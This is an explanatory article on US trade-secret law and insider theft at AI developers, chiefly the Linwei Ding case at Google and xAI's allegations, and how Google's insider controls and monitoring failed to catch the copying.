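# Insider trade-secret theft cases at Google, xAI and other AI developers

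## What is an AI trade secret, and when is taking one a crime?

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. AI developers have many trade secrets, and since 2024 US prosecutors and several of these companies have gone to court over employees they accuse of taking them. The two best-known cases concern Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, and Xuechen Li, an engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI. A federal jury convicted Ding of theft and economic espionage in January 2026, but a judge has since thrown out the espionage part of the verdict. xAI accuses Li of copying the source code of its Grok model before leaving. Both men were insiders, meaning people whose jobs give them access to a company's systems, buildings or information.

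Congress made trade-secret theft a federal crime in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let owners sue under federal law as well as existing state laws. Federal district courts receive more than a thousand trade-secret cases a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Trade Secrets Law in the United States* (2023). The same primer explains why a company might choose secrecy over a patent. A patent gives its owner a monopoly for about twenty years, but the inventor has to publish the invention. A secret can last indefinitely, but a rival who works out the same thing independently may use it freely. In a field where methods go out of date quickly, twenty years of protection is often not worth publishing the invention.

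### What AI developers keep secret

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Ding lists seven categories of alleged trade secrets, all about the hardware and software that train and run large models. Several cover the TPU (Tensor Processing Unit), the chip that Google designs for this work: the internal specifications of its main components, the machines that house it, and the software that spreads a job across thousands of chips. Others cover a custom network card and Google's systems built around GPUs, the general-purpose AI chips it buys from another company.

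A rival with these papers could not make a TPU without a chip factory, but it could avoid much of the trial and error in designing its own chip. The software designs may be of more immediate use. Making thousands of chips work as one computer is hard, and a company that has bought ordinary GPUs could apply Google's solutions to them.

xAI's list, from its autumn 2025 complaint against OpenAI, runs wider. As the law firm Beck Reed Riden summarises the allegations, it includes Grok's source code and architecture, the processes for training and fine-tuning the model, methods for cabling, powering and cooling data centres, and business information such as product roadmaps and supplier prices. Source code lets a thief run or adapt a rival's tools and read off the design choices in them. A training method saves its new owner the cost of all the experiments that failed, and it may fit on a page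 or in someone's memory. Business plans help a competitor to outbid for equipment or time a product launch, though they go stale fast.

Neither list includes model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Weights are the most directly useful thing to steal, because anyone who has them, along with suitable hardware and software, can run the model without paying to train it. A thief could also retrain the copy to remove its safeguards, and the developer could not switch it off.

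### The legal definition

Section 1839 of title 18 of the U.S. Code defines a trade secret for both criminal and civil law. The definition can apply to "all forms and types" of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, in any medium. Its examples include designs, methods and program code, and its wording does not exclude model weights. Such information is a trade secret only if it also meets tests of secrecy, value and protection.

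Information is secret if others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot learn it easily, or in the statute's words, if it is not "readily ascertainable through proper means". Until 2016 the test was whether "the public" knew the information or could readily learn it. A technique that every chip designer knows therefore no longer counts as secret, even if few people outside the field know it. Proper means include reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) and independent invention. According to the indictment, Google's customers used TPUs over the internet through Google Cloud, so a competitor would have no chip to take apart.

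A trade secret's value has to come from its secrecy. Potential value is enough, so an unreleased design qualifies. Value and secrecy are separate requirements. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, pointed out in *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026) that information can be secret but useless, or useful but widely known.

Protection means that the owner "has taken reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. This is the only part of the definition that concerns the owner's conduct, and much of the argument is about it.

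Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, but the skills and talents a person develops at work cannot. A novel combination of facts can also qualify, even if every one of them is public. An engineer who has learned to sense when a training run is going wrong may use that skill after changing jobs, but a memorised table of the former employer's settings could be a trade secret. Plenty of know-how presumably falls between these two examples.

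### Three legal routes

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Civil suit (section 1836) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | Federal prosecutors | Federal prosecutors, with senior approval | The owner |
| Who must stand to gain | Anyone but the owner, economically | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one, in any way | Nobody |
| State of mind | Intent to convert the secret to that benefit, and intent or knowledge that the owner will suffer injury | Intent or knowledge that the foreign party will benefit | Knowledge, or reason to know, that the means were improper |
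| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not |
| Consequence for an individual | Up to 10 years in prison a count, and a fine | Up to 15 years in prison a count, and a fine of up to $5 million | Court orders and damages |

Under the U.S. Code text that begins with *§ 1831. Economic espionage*, both crimes cover stealing, copying, downloading, uploading, sending or knowingly receiving a secret, as well as attempting or conspiring to do so. They differ in who benefits. A "foreign instrumentality" is a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates, so a private company does not qualify merely by being abroad. But the foreign benefit need not be economic, and prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant meant to harm the owner. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C.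 § 1831)* reserves the charge for cases with evidence of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsors or coordinates.

Prosecutors also have discretion, and the Department of Justice does not read the 1996 Act as requiring a federal prosecution for every theft of a trade secret. Under *9-59.000*, a chapter of the department's manual for federal prosecutors, they weigh foreign involvement, the harm to the owner, the type of secret, the deterrent value of a prosecution and whether a civil suit would be enough before charging either crime. An espionage charge also needs approval from the head of the National Security Division.

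An owner who sues has less to prove than a prosecutor. The civil wrong, misappropriation, covers acquiring a secret by improper means, such as breaching a duty to maintain secrecy, as well as disclosing or using it. Under *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings*, a judge can issue an injunction, but not one that stops someone from taking a new job merely because of what that person knows. The judge can also award the owner's losses, the defendant's unjust gains or a reasonable royalty, and can add up to twice that sum for wilful and malicious conduct. The owner must sue within three years of the day it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it. Winning against the new employer is harder, because the owner must tie that company to the secret, and proof of use is difficult to get from outside.

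Even a verdict based on strong evidence can be overturned on appeal. In *Comet*, three senior engineers left a maker of chip-manufacturing components for a rival, taking thousands of confidential files, and gave the rival complete designs within nine days. A jury awarded $40 million, half of it punitive, even though the rival had not yet released a product, because the damages were based on the research costs it had avoided. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told jurors that the rival must prove the information was readily ascertainable, when under the federal statute the owner must prove that it was not. One of the three appeal judges thought the error was harmless given the strength of the evidence.

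### One email, three cases

Suppose an engineer at a chip company emails the design file for an unreleased AI chip from a work account to a personal one. The company keeps the file in a folder that only the design team can open, and the engineer signed a confidentiality agreement when hired.

The company can sue straight away. It has to show that the file probably meets the definition of a trade secret and that the engineer probably acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. A written rule against sending files to private accounts would help its case. The engineer might answer that they already had access to the file for work and that no outsider ever saw it. If nothing else happened, a judge might well order the engineer to delete the copy and award the company little or no money.

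On those facts there is no criminal theft. An engineer who wanted to finish a drawing over the weekend broke a policy, but did not intend to use the secret for the profit of anyone but its owner. A jury could infer that intent if the engineer had been setting up a competing firm and the file had nothing to do with the engineer's own work. LexPlug's *United States v. Du*, a case brief on a 2014 appeal, describes similar evidence against a General Motors engineer: downloads of documents unrelated to the job, kept after the job ended, and a rival venture that stood to benefit from them.

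If the company had already published the design, the file would not be a trade secret, and the defendant could not be convicted of stealing one. A charge of attempt could still succeed, because under the Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)* it is enough that the defendant reasonably believed the information was a trade secret.

For economic espionage, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the engineer meant or knew that a foreign government or something it controls would benefit. A buyer in another country is not enough. The email on the company's server would look the same whatever the engineer intended, so prosecutors would need other evidence. Messages offering the file to a state-run laboratory would be strong evidence. A slide telling private investors that the chip would be good for the nation would be much weaker.

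### How much protection is "reasonable"?

Congress never defined "reasonable measures." According to the House committee report on the 1996 Act, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies ‘Reasonable Efforts’ Standard for DTSA Trade Secret Protection*, what counts as reasonable depends on the field and the information. *Reasonable Cybersecurity Measures* (2025), a law review article, says computer networks make the term even harder to define because good cybersecurity practice keeps changing.

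*Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a case about printing presses reproduced by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, best explains the test. Rockwell kept its drawings of replacement parts in a vault and made its 200 engineers and its outside machine shops sign confidentiality agreements. But it let all of them make copies and didn't require the shops to return the drawings, so tens of thousands of copies were in circulation. A lower court decided that Rockwell no longer had any trade secrets. Judge Richard Posner, applying Illinois law for the appeals court, revived the case. He wrote that "perfect security is not optimum security" because stricter rules would have made work harder. A ban on copying, for example, would force a whole team to crowd around one drawing. Except in extreme cases, a jury must decide whether the benefits of extra protection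 would have outweighed the burden.

Later courts have not demanded much, at least at the start of a suit. In *Samuel Sherbrooke Corporate, Ltd v. Gabriel Mayer* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that an owner could get past the pleading stage, where a court takes the owner's allegations as true, by alleging only a confidentiality agreement. Crowell's *No Employee NDA?* reports that a Virginia judge went further in July 2026 and let a claim proceed although the employee had never signed such an agreement. Owners do lose if they appear to have done nothing to protect their secrets. Mondaq's *Court Rejects DTSA Claim Over Inadequate Efforts To Protect Alleged Trade Secrets* describes a company that had neither asked for an agreement nor told the defendant that the material was confidential.

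The reasonable-measures test has not given criminal defendants an easy defence either. In *United States v. Howley* (2013), as summarised by Justia, a guard at a Goodyear tyre factory reminded visiting engineers that cameras were forbidden. One engineer, left without an escort for a few minutes, took photographs with a phone. The appeals court upheld the convictions and rejected the argument that Goodyear had failed to take reasonable measures.

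Security measures can be legally reasonable even if they failed to prevent a theft. Every theft case involves measures that failed, so no victim could win if failure made them unreasonable. A company may therefore satisfy a court with controls that would not stop a patient, determined employee who has permission to open the files.

The reasonable-measures test also influences what companies tell a court about their security. The owner, or the government in a prosecution, has to prove that the owner took reasonable measures to protect the secret. Good precautions also help with the rest of the case. Posner argued that the harder a secret was to get honestly, the likelier it is that the defendant got it dishonestly, and that an owner who spends money guarding something probably thinks it valuable. Prosecutors accordingly wrote in the Ding indictment that Google took reasonable measures, which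 Ding disputed, and xAI emphasized restricted access, multi-factor login and monitoring of unusual downloads in its amended complaint. Lying would be risky, since the other side can demand the records, but a company still has an incentive to emphasize the controls it had and not mention that it thought them weak.

### Insider controls

Insider controls are the measures that limit what insiders can reach, record what they do, flag suspicious acts and cut off access. The Department of Justice alleged examples of all four at Google:

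- **Limiting access.** Only employees whose duties related to the subject could open the files that later became the trade secrets in the case.
- **Logging.** Google recorded activity on its network, including transfers to file-storage services such as Google Drive and Dropbox.
- **Flagging.** If an employee's account logged in from one place while the same employee's badge opened a door in another, Google's system generated an "Impossible Location Signal" and alerted the security team.
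- **Cutting off.** In late December 2023 Google suspended Ding's network access and locked his laptop remotely.

A confidentiality agreement counts towards reasonable measures and gives the owner grounds to sue, but it belongs in none of these groups because it does not stop or record transfers.

Data loss prevention software monitors files leaving a company's devices or network and flags or blocks some transfers. *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict*, from the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, advises clients to use it to detect large downloads, the use of external drives and unusual emailing of code. It is designed to catch transfers like the invented engineer's email, but how much it catches depends on its rules. Prosecutors said Google's system monitored and logged "certain data transfers", not necessarily all of them, and a log helps only if a person or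 an automatic check reviews it in time. Stricter rules raise Posner's concern about cost again, because engineers move files all day for good reasons and would soon ask for exemptions if the software blocked every unusual transfer.

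## How did Linwei Ding copy Google's files without being stopped?

Google's systems logged Linwei Ding's uploads, but nobody at the company looked for them until late December 2023. His first known upload was on 21 May 2022, and Google did not learn of the copying until 587 days later. It looked only because someone outside the company had told it about a talk Ding gave in Beijing.

This account comes from two indictments, which contain allegations, and from Ding's trial in San Francisco in January 2026. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026), by a reporter who attended the trial, describes it most fully. The jury found that Ding stole trade secrets, and that finding stands, although the judge acquitted him of economic espionage in August 2026, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The verdict does not settle every detail,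 and many still rest on witnesses and Google's records.

### Notes, uploads and two start-ups

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019, after he had worked for the chip-design companies Marvell and Cadence. According to the Department of Justice, he worked on the software platform that runs Google's supercomputing data centres, including software that makes GPUs work efficiently. His job gave him permission to read confidential documents about the data centres' hardware and software and the AI models they ran.

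Ding was also a keen note-taker who used the Apple Notes app on his work MacBook to summarise a self-help book, give himself advice about soft skills, and save text and screenshots from Moma, Google's intranet. His lawyers told the jury that the files in the case were personal notes to help him remember his work at Google. His habit of saving work material does make it hard to say when his copying stopped being note-taking. However, in an order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria cited "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his new company when he "surreptitiously uploaded" the secrets.

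Ding began exchanging messages with a recruiter in China in August 2020. From 2021 to early 2022, the recruiter put him in touch with six companies, without much success. Meituan, a delivery company, thought he had too little GPU research experience. The recruiter then introduced him to Yuan Ye, the head of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu, and in May 2022 the two arranged a video call.

On 21 May Ding turned 129 of his notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He did the same in June and July. The Wire China reports that he uploaded nearly 600 documents in total, and prosecutors alleged that 55 of them were trade secrets. In June Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month, and he accepted. His Google contract barred outside work directly related to the company's business, and prosecutors say he never told Google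 about Rongshu.

In August Yuan asked whether Ding had heard of Moma and suggested he tell Rongshu's software group about it. Yuan also asked whether there were confidentiality requirements. Ding replied that the documents were subject to them, "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job". His answer is close to the legal distinction between trade secrets and an employee's skills, but he was still working at Google.

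Ding flew to China on 29 October 2022 and stayed until 25 March 2023, while still a Google employee. Prosecutors alleged that from about December he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. ChatGPT had just come out, and by February he and Yuan were planning a supercomputer for training large language models. They hired consultants, prepared a pitch for $5 million to $8 million and met three well-known investment firms in April. None invested, and one, Sinovation Ventures, wanted a more detailed technical explanation.

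Prosecutors dated a second batch of uploads to 2023, around the time Ding was setting up his own company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In closing arguments, they told jurors that Ding uploaded more documents whenever investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The dates support this only in part. Ding uploaded the 55 alleged secrets from the summer of 2022 while he was still looking for a job, months before the first investor meeting in the indictment. The later uploads fit better, since the period named in the charges ends on 17 April 2023, the day Yuan told investors at a meeting that Ding was Rongshu's technology chief.

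Ding left Rongshu in late April, and the long series of uploads stopped on 2 May. On 30 May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, as chief executive of a new company called Zhisuan. Zhisuan planned to develop software to make thousands of AI chips work as one supercomputer, which is close to what Ding did at Google.

The incubator, MiraclePlus, wanted a demonstration video and two references. On 19 August Ding uploaded a video from his work computer to his personal account and let anyone with the link watch it. A MiraclePlus executive watched it three days later. Prosecutors alleged that the product Ding explained in the video was Google's own technology. He named a Google vice-president who had never met him as one reference. An FBI agent told jurors that Ding used a fake email account to impersonate the vice-president, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. When a MiraclePlus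 intern asked for a call, the supposed vice-president said he would prefer telephone to video. The next day Ding downloaded a voice-changing program to his work laptop. It is unclear whether the call took place.

MiraclePlus accepted Ding, and that autumn he hired a small team and toured China to meet possible partners, including the state-owned Lingang Group. When a colleague praised their pitch, Ding replied, "I won't dare go back to the U.S. for some time now." On 24 November 2023 he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. On one slide he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms of this size. On another he described the plan for Google's platform as "Replicate and upgrade it". The next day MiraclePlus published a summary of the business and a biography in which it credited Ding with building the platform at Google.

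### From the first alert to the FBI search

On 2 December, while still in China, Ding uploaded 66 more files from his work computer to a second personal account. This time Google noticed, and on 8 December one of its senior investigators, Bradley Fuller, interviewed him by video. Fuller had Ding sign a statement that he had deleted everything, then closed the case.

Six days after the interview, Ding booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. Less than two weeks before he resigned, he also moved the stolen files from his first personal account to his own computer, according to the trial evidence summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have moved them after telling Google in writing that he had no files left.

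The Wire China reports that the outside tip came on the night of 28 December, while according to the indictment, Google learned of the Beijing talk "on or about" the 29th. Nobody has publicly identified the sender. Google suspended Ding's network access about an hour after the tip, and he spent part of the next morning on campus trying to log in. He then emailed his supervisor from a private address, saying there must have been some mistake. Meanwhile, Google's security staff searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. They collected his laptop and phone from his house on 4 January, and Google referred the case to the FBI the next day.

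That left two days before his flight. At about six in the morning on Saturday 6 January, 18 police officers and FBI agents came to Ding's house with a search warrant and broke down the door when nobody answered. They seized his devices and took his passport. Agents then questioned him in a car for about three hours without reading him his rights. Judge Chhabria excluded Ding's statements for that reason in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (2025), but he let prosecutors use the contents of the devices because Ding had given up the passwords voluntarily. A week after the search, the FBI searched the two personal accounts under a second warrant and found the main collection of files in the first account.

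The dates give these intervals:

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First upload, 21 May 2022 | Discovery, 29 December 2023 | 587 |
| End of the main series of uploads, 2 May 2023 | Discovery | 241 |
| Beijing pitch, 24 November 2023 | Discovery | 35 |
| Upload of 66 files, 2 December 2023 | Interview, 8 December 2023 | 6 |
| Interview | Discovery | 21 |
| Discovery | Referral to the FBI, 5 January 2024 | 7 |

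### Why the number of files kept growing

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) accused Ding of uploading more than 500 files. The figure rose to more than 1,000 a year later and to 1,255 documents at trial.

| | March 2024 | February 2025 | Trial, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material uploaded | More than 500 files | More than 1,000 files | 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages |
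| Alleged trade secrets | Four sets of specifications | Seven categories | 105 documents in the seven categories |
| Charges | Four of theft | Seven of theft, seven of economic espionage | The same fourteen |

Both indictments list the same personal account and the same first and last dates for the copying, so prosecutors had not found a new round of thefts. Neither document explains the increase, but investigators were presumably still going through the account when prosecutors brought the first charges. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gives the totals for the trial. Bloomberg Government's report on the opening statements gives the figure as 14,000 "files", which seems to be a mistake for 14,000 pages.

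Only about one in twelve of the documents Ding took, 105 in all, were alleged to contain trade secrets. They were longer than the rest on average, so their 2,425 pages made up about a sixth of the material.

The substance of the charges also changed. In 2024 the four counts covered two versions of the TPU, Google's systems for running GPUs, and the cluster management system, which assigns work to the chips in a data centre. The 2025 indictment rearranged this material into five categories, three for TPUs and their software and two for GPU machines and their software. It also added two categories for the SmartNIC, Google's custom network card. Cluster management, the kind of system Zhisuan proposed to build, no longer has its own category, but the TPU and GPU software categories include programs that divide groups of chips among different jobs.

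### Restricted access

Google had a rule that employees could open sensitive files only if their duties related to the subject. The rule was meant to keep secrets from people who didn't need them for work.

Ding had a use for many of them because he worked on data-centre software, and the rule let him read about data centres. He could also copy any document he could open, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that Google restricted copying more than reading. The control did stop him at least once, on 28 December, two days after he resigned, when the system refused him some of the documents he tried to open on Moma.

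It is less clear how many employees had access under the rule. Defence lawyers said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). It is also not known how many of the documents Ding needed. The indictment describes his job mostly as work on GPU software, which he could probably have done without the internal specifications of a TPU's components.

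### Data loss prevention

Google's data loss prevention software neither flagged nor blocked the uploads of 2022 and early 2023.

Google says its software did not recognise the material Ding copied. *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a security manager told jurors Ding's cutting and pasting removed the information that identified Google as the author. Matt Linton, a member of the security team that investigated Ding, testified that a tool called WebProtect relied on context such as the names of a document's Google authors or the internal folder it came from. The notes that Ding turned into PDFs no longer had this context.

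It is unclear whether Ding chose this method to hide the copying. Prosecutors told the jury that he had bypassed Google's monitoring, but the indictment alleges only that the method "helped DING evade immediate detection". He may have used it out of habit, since he had kept notes in the same app since his first day at Google, long before he had anything to hide. His intent hardly matters for judging Google's control, because an honest engineer with the same habit could have sent hundreds of pages of confidential material to a private account, and Google's software would have missed that too.

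It is also unclear from the testimony why the number of files did not set off an alert. WebProtect may not have recognised the contents of the PDFs, but Google's systems logged that a work laptop was sending them to a personal account, including 129 on the first day. Google did notice the 66 files of 2 December 2023. Some of them contained information about Google employees, and investigators worried that Ding was about to change jobs and take colleagues with him. The contents may have made the difference, or Google may have tightened its rules since 2022, but the company has not said which.

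There is also no sign that anyone at Google noticed the demonstration video until the investigation. Yet Ding uploaded it from his work computer in August 2023, between the two episodes, and that computer's activity logs recorded the MiraclePlus executive watching it.

### Location checks, limits on access from China and badge records

Google's "Impossible Location Signal" alerts the company when an employee's badge and account are in use in different places. It could detect a stolen password or a borrowed badge, as in Ding's case.

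Before leaving for China, Ding gave his badge to an intern and asked her to scan it from time to time. Security cameras recorded another employee scanning it on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023. The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was going to raise money for a start-up. She also said it was not uncommon for employees to scan badges for one another after Google began requiring people to return to the office in 2023.

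The Wire China concludes that Google should have known from the laptop's internet address that Ding was in China and failed to flag the mismatch with his badge scans. That seems right, but it leaves open whether Google's systems missed the mismatch or raised an alert that nobody acted on. The upload on 2 December may not have been enough to trigger an alert, because that was a Saturday and prosecutors listed no badge scan for that day. A login from China on the following Monday should have been enough, but the public accounts do not list his logins for that week. If the intern was right about how often people scanned badges for each other, the security team may also have seen so many mismatches that they paid little attention to one more, though that is a guess.

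Google also required employees to report remote work from abroad, and its network automatically limited access for anyone travelling to China, North Korea or Iran, presumably to protect sensitive material where it was at greatest risk. Prosecutors say Ding uploaded the 66 files from Google's network while he was in China, so whatever limits applied to him did not prevent the uploads.

An automatic limit works only if the system can detect where the employee is. It is not publicly known whether Ding reported his trips or whether Google's software detected that he was in China. This matters more for his earlier 147-day stay than for the few weeks in late 2023. Prosecutors did not say whether he logged in to Google's network during the longer stay or what his managers thought he was doing.

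Badge records are meant to show who entered a building, but Ding's wrongly indicated that he had entered when someone else was using his badge. The entrance cameras were a good safeguard against this because they filmed the person holding the badge, but investigators watched the footage only on or about 29 December, after the tip. By then, it could be used as evidence against Ding, but it was too late to prevent anything.

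### The interview and the self-deletion affidavit

The meeting on 8 December was Google's best chance to find the main theft without outside help. It began at 9 a.m. in California, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that "the room was very dark", that Ding looked slightly dishevelled and that he did not seem to be in the office. The badge system recorded Ding entering the California office that day.

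Fuller asked whether Ding was looking to leave Google. Ding said he was not looking for a job and did not have another one. According to the indictment, he said he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work at Google. He then signed a self-deletion affidavit, an employee's statement that he has deleted all company information in his personal possession. It covered all his devices and accounts, and in it he declared, "I no longer have access to such information outside the scope of my employment."

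A statement like this can remind a careless employee to get rid of leftover files, and it gives the company written proof of a lie if the employee keeps something. But it depends on the honesty of the person under suspicion, and Google does not seem to have checked it. More than a thousand of its confidential files were then in Ding's other personal account. Google's own network history listed the uploads, so Fuller could have learned about them without seeing inside that account. Investigators searched that history three weeks later and found them.

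Why nobody ran the search on 8 December is, to my mind, the most important open question about Google's response.

The 66 files and Ding's plausible excuse may have looked like an ordinary breach of policy, which large companies see often, and Fuller had no evidence yet of a start-up or a flight. MiraclePlus had published Ding's biography thirteen days earlier, but an investigator would have had to think to look for it. Ding's resignation on 26 December should have raised more doubt, since it contradicted what he had told Fuller 18 days before, but there is no public sign that anyone reopened the case because of it before the tip arrived.

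### The lockout

Google acted quickly to stop further copying but more slowly to preserve evidence. It suspended Ding's network access about an hour after it heard of the Beijing talk. At 7:30 the next morning, Ding entered the Sunnyvale campus with a guest badge and tried several times to log in. At about 8:00, he deleted files amounting to thousands of PDF pages from his work laptop, emptied the trash folder and removed the voice-changing program. Google locked the laptop completely half an hour later.

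The deletions helped Ding little, because the laptop's activity log recorded them and the uploaded copies were still in his personal account. With a different employee, Google could have lost its evidence in the overnight gap between suspending the account and locking the laptop. Google has not explained the gap. It is also odd that Ding got in, because according to the indictment, guests had to register in advance and an employee had to escort them at all times. The reports of the trial do not mention who gave him the guest badge or whether anyone went with him.

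Google also waited a week before calling the FBI. It may have needed the time to work out what Ding had taken, but he had a ticket to Beijing for 7 January. If Google had waited three more days, he would probably have been there when the agents came.

### Three trillion log entries a day

At the trial, Google's security officials pointed to the amount of data they have to deal with. A system called Santa records about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, or about 35 million a second, and no human team could read more than a tiny sample. The software that tracks uploads and downloads from company devices records a more manageable 6 million events a day.

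Even 6 million is a lot when nearly all of them are innocent. Suppose Google had a rule that raised a false alarm only once in every 100,000 transfers, which would be very accurate. The security team would still get

6,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 60 false alarms a day.

If each false alarm took an hour to check, eight people could do the work, and Google could easily afford them. But if one in 1,000 transfers instead set off a false alarm, there would be 6,000 a day, and Google would need about 750 people. Google's actual false-alarm rate is not public.

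Thefts are so rare that false alarms would outnumber them in either case. Over the 587 days, the software would have recorded about 3.5 billion transfers. If each of Ding's 1,255 documents counted as one transfer, his share was about one in 2.8 million. At the better of the two rates, a rule that caught all 1,255 would also have produced about 35,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 29 would have been about Ding. This base-rate problem gives a company a good reason to use narrow rules, such as flagging only files with Google's identifiers, but rules of that kind missed Ding's PDFs.

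The calculation treats each file separately, though, and Ding uploaded files in batches. On 21 May 2022 he uploaded 129, about twice the number of false alarms that the imagined rule would produce across the whole company. Ranking employees by the number of files they had sent to private accounts might have put him near the top. His rank would depend on how many other people at Google upload their notes or family photographs in bulk, which outsiders cannot know.

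Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who follows Chinese economic espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific" and that there were "a lot of failures all the way around". He was judging from outside and in hindsight. Google's witnesses, however, had reason to defend the company's security measures, because the prosecution needed the jury to believe that they were reasonable and that Ding had got round them.

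Google's argument is the stronger one for the summer of 2022. It had no particular reason to suspect Ding, and searching billions of transfers for one engineer's notes is hard to do well. Eftimiades's criticism is much stronger for December 2023. Once Google's own software had flagged the 66 files, Fuller knew which employee to investigate. He needed only that employee's log entries, so the size of the logs no longer mattered much.

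## Why was Ding's theft conviction upheld and his espionage conviction thrown out?

Judge Chhabria upheld the theft conviction because there was strong evidence that Ding already meant to profit from Google's secrets when he uploaded them. He threw out the espionage conviction because the evidence linking Ding to Chinese state bodies dates from the autumn of 2023, months after the charged uploads had ended.

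The defence spent much of the trial on an earlier question, which was whether the files were trade secrets at all.

### The espionage charges before trial

Prosecutors initially charged Ding with four counts of theft. In February 2025 they raised the total to fourteen, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of alleged secrets.

Ding asked Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets to anyone. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that Chhabria rejected both arguments. The title of section 1831 contains the word "espionage", but its text does not require a foreign government to have taken part or the secrets to have been disclosed. The thief need only intend or know that the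 theft will benefit a foreign government, and the benefit can be reputational, strategic or tactical. This reading is broader than the Ninth Circuit's guidance for juries, which describes the charge as covering state-sponsored intelligence activity.

Even under the broad reading, prosecutors still had to prove what Ding had in mind, and they offered three theories. Two were that he knew about China's AI initiatives and that he wanted to advance the country's AI goals. Chhabria wrote that the idea of Ding meaning to help the Chinese government, "as opposed to benefiting himself through an opportunity PRC was providing, seems dubious". The third theory relied on an internal memo from Ding's company that described marketing its services to public universities and city governments. Chhabria held that this was enough to let the charges go to trial. At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations,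 if true, would amount to the crime, so Chhabria did not have to decide whether Ding already had those customers in mind when he copied the files.

Chhabria was uneasy about the case more generally. At a hearing in April 2025, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if it had involved a different country, according to Law360. Prosecutor Casey Boome tried to answer that kind of suspicion in his opening statement, which The Wire China quotes. He said it is no crime to start a business in China or to want China to succeed. He described the crime as taking technology, building a business on it and "then offer[ing] to help a foreign government build the very same technology", which places the offer to the government after the theft.

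### Were the files trade secrets?

Ding's lawyers argued that the 105 documents in the case met no part of the legal definition of a trade secret because they were not secret, Google had not taken reasonable steps to protect them, and they had little value on their own.

Their strongest fact about protection was that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents. This seems to conflict with Google's rule limiting access to employees whose duties related to the subject. Both could be true if the tighter limits applied to only some of the 105 documents, or if Google defined "related" very broadly. The rule can't have done much to limit who saw the widely available documents.

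However, information can stay secret even when many employees have access to it, if those employees have a duty of confidence. In the Rockwell case about printing presses, 200 engineers could copy the drawings, and the appeals court still left it to a jury to decide whether the company's precautions were reasonable. Google's figure is 800 times as large, so the defence has a stronger argument than Rockwell's opponent had, but it is the same kind of argument.

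The lawyers also criticised how Google labelled its documents. Some had no confidentiality notice, while Google had marked others "Confidential" for no good reason, including an image of a cartoon. "No one seemed to know what the system was," defence lawyer Grant Fondo told jurors in closing, according to Bloomberg Government. Employees rely on labels to know what they may share, and they will learn to ignore a "Confidential" label if the company puts it on material that doesn't need it.

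Ding seems to have understood that the documents were confidential. In August 2022 he told Yuan, the head of Rongshu, that the documents on Google's intranet were subject to confidentiality requirements. But when the FBI questioned him in January 2024, he said he had thought "confidential" meant confidential from competitors, and that he took notes only for his career. An agent asked whether Google might see a Chinese start-up as a competitor, and Ding replied that he had not thought of it like that. The jury never heard this exchange because Chhabria had excluded the interview.

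On secrecy, the defence pointed out that Google had published some of the technology in patents. A published patent ends the secrecy of whatever it discloses. But a patent on a way of connecting chips need not disclose the dimensions, settings and software that Google actually uses, so these could remain secret. The government's technical expert testified that the technology was not publicly available (Miller, 2026, *Google data center technology extremely valuable, not public, US jury told*). Each document would have to be compared with the patents to decide whether it added anything to them.

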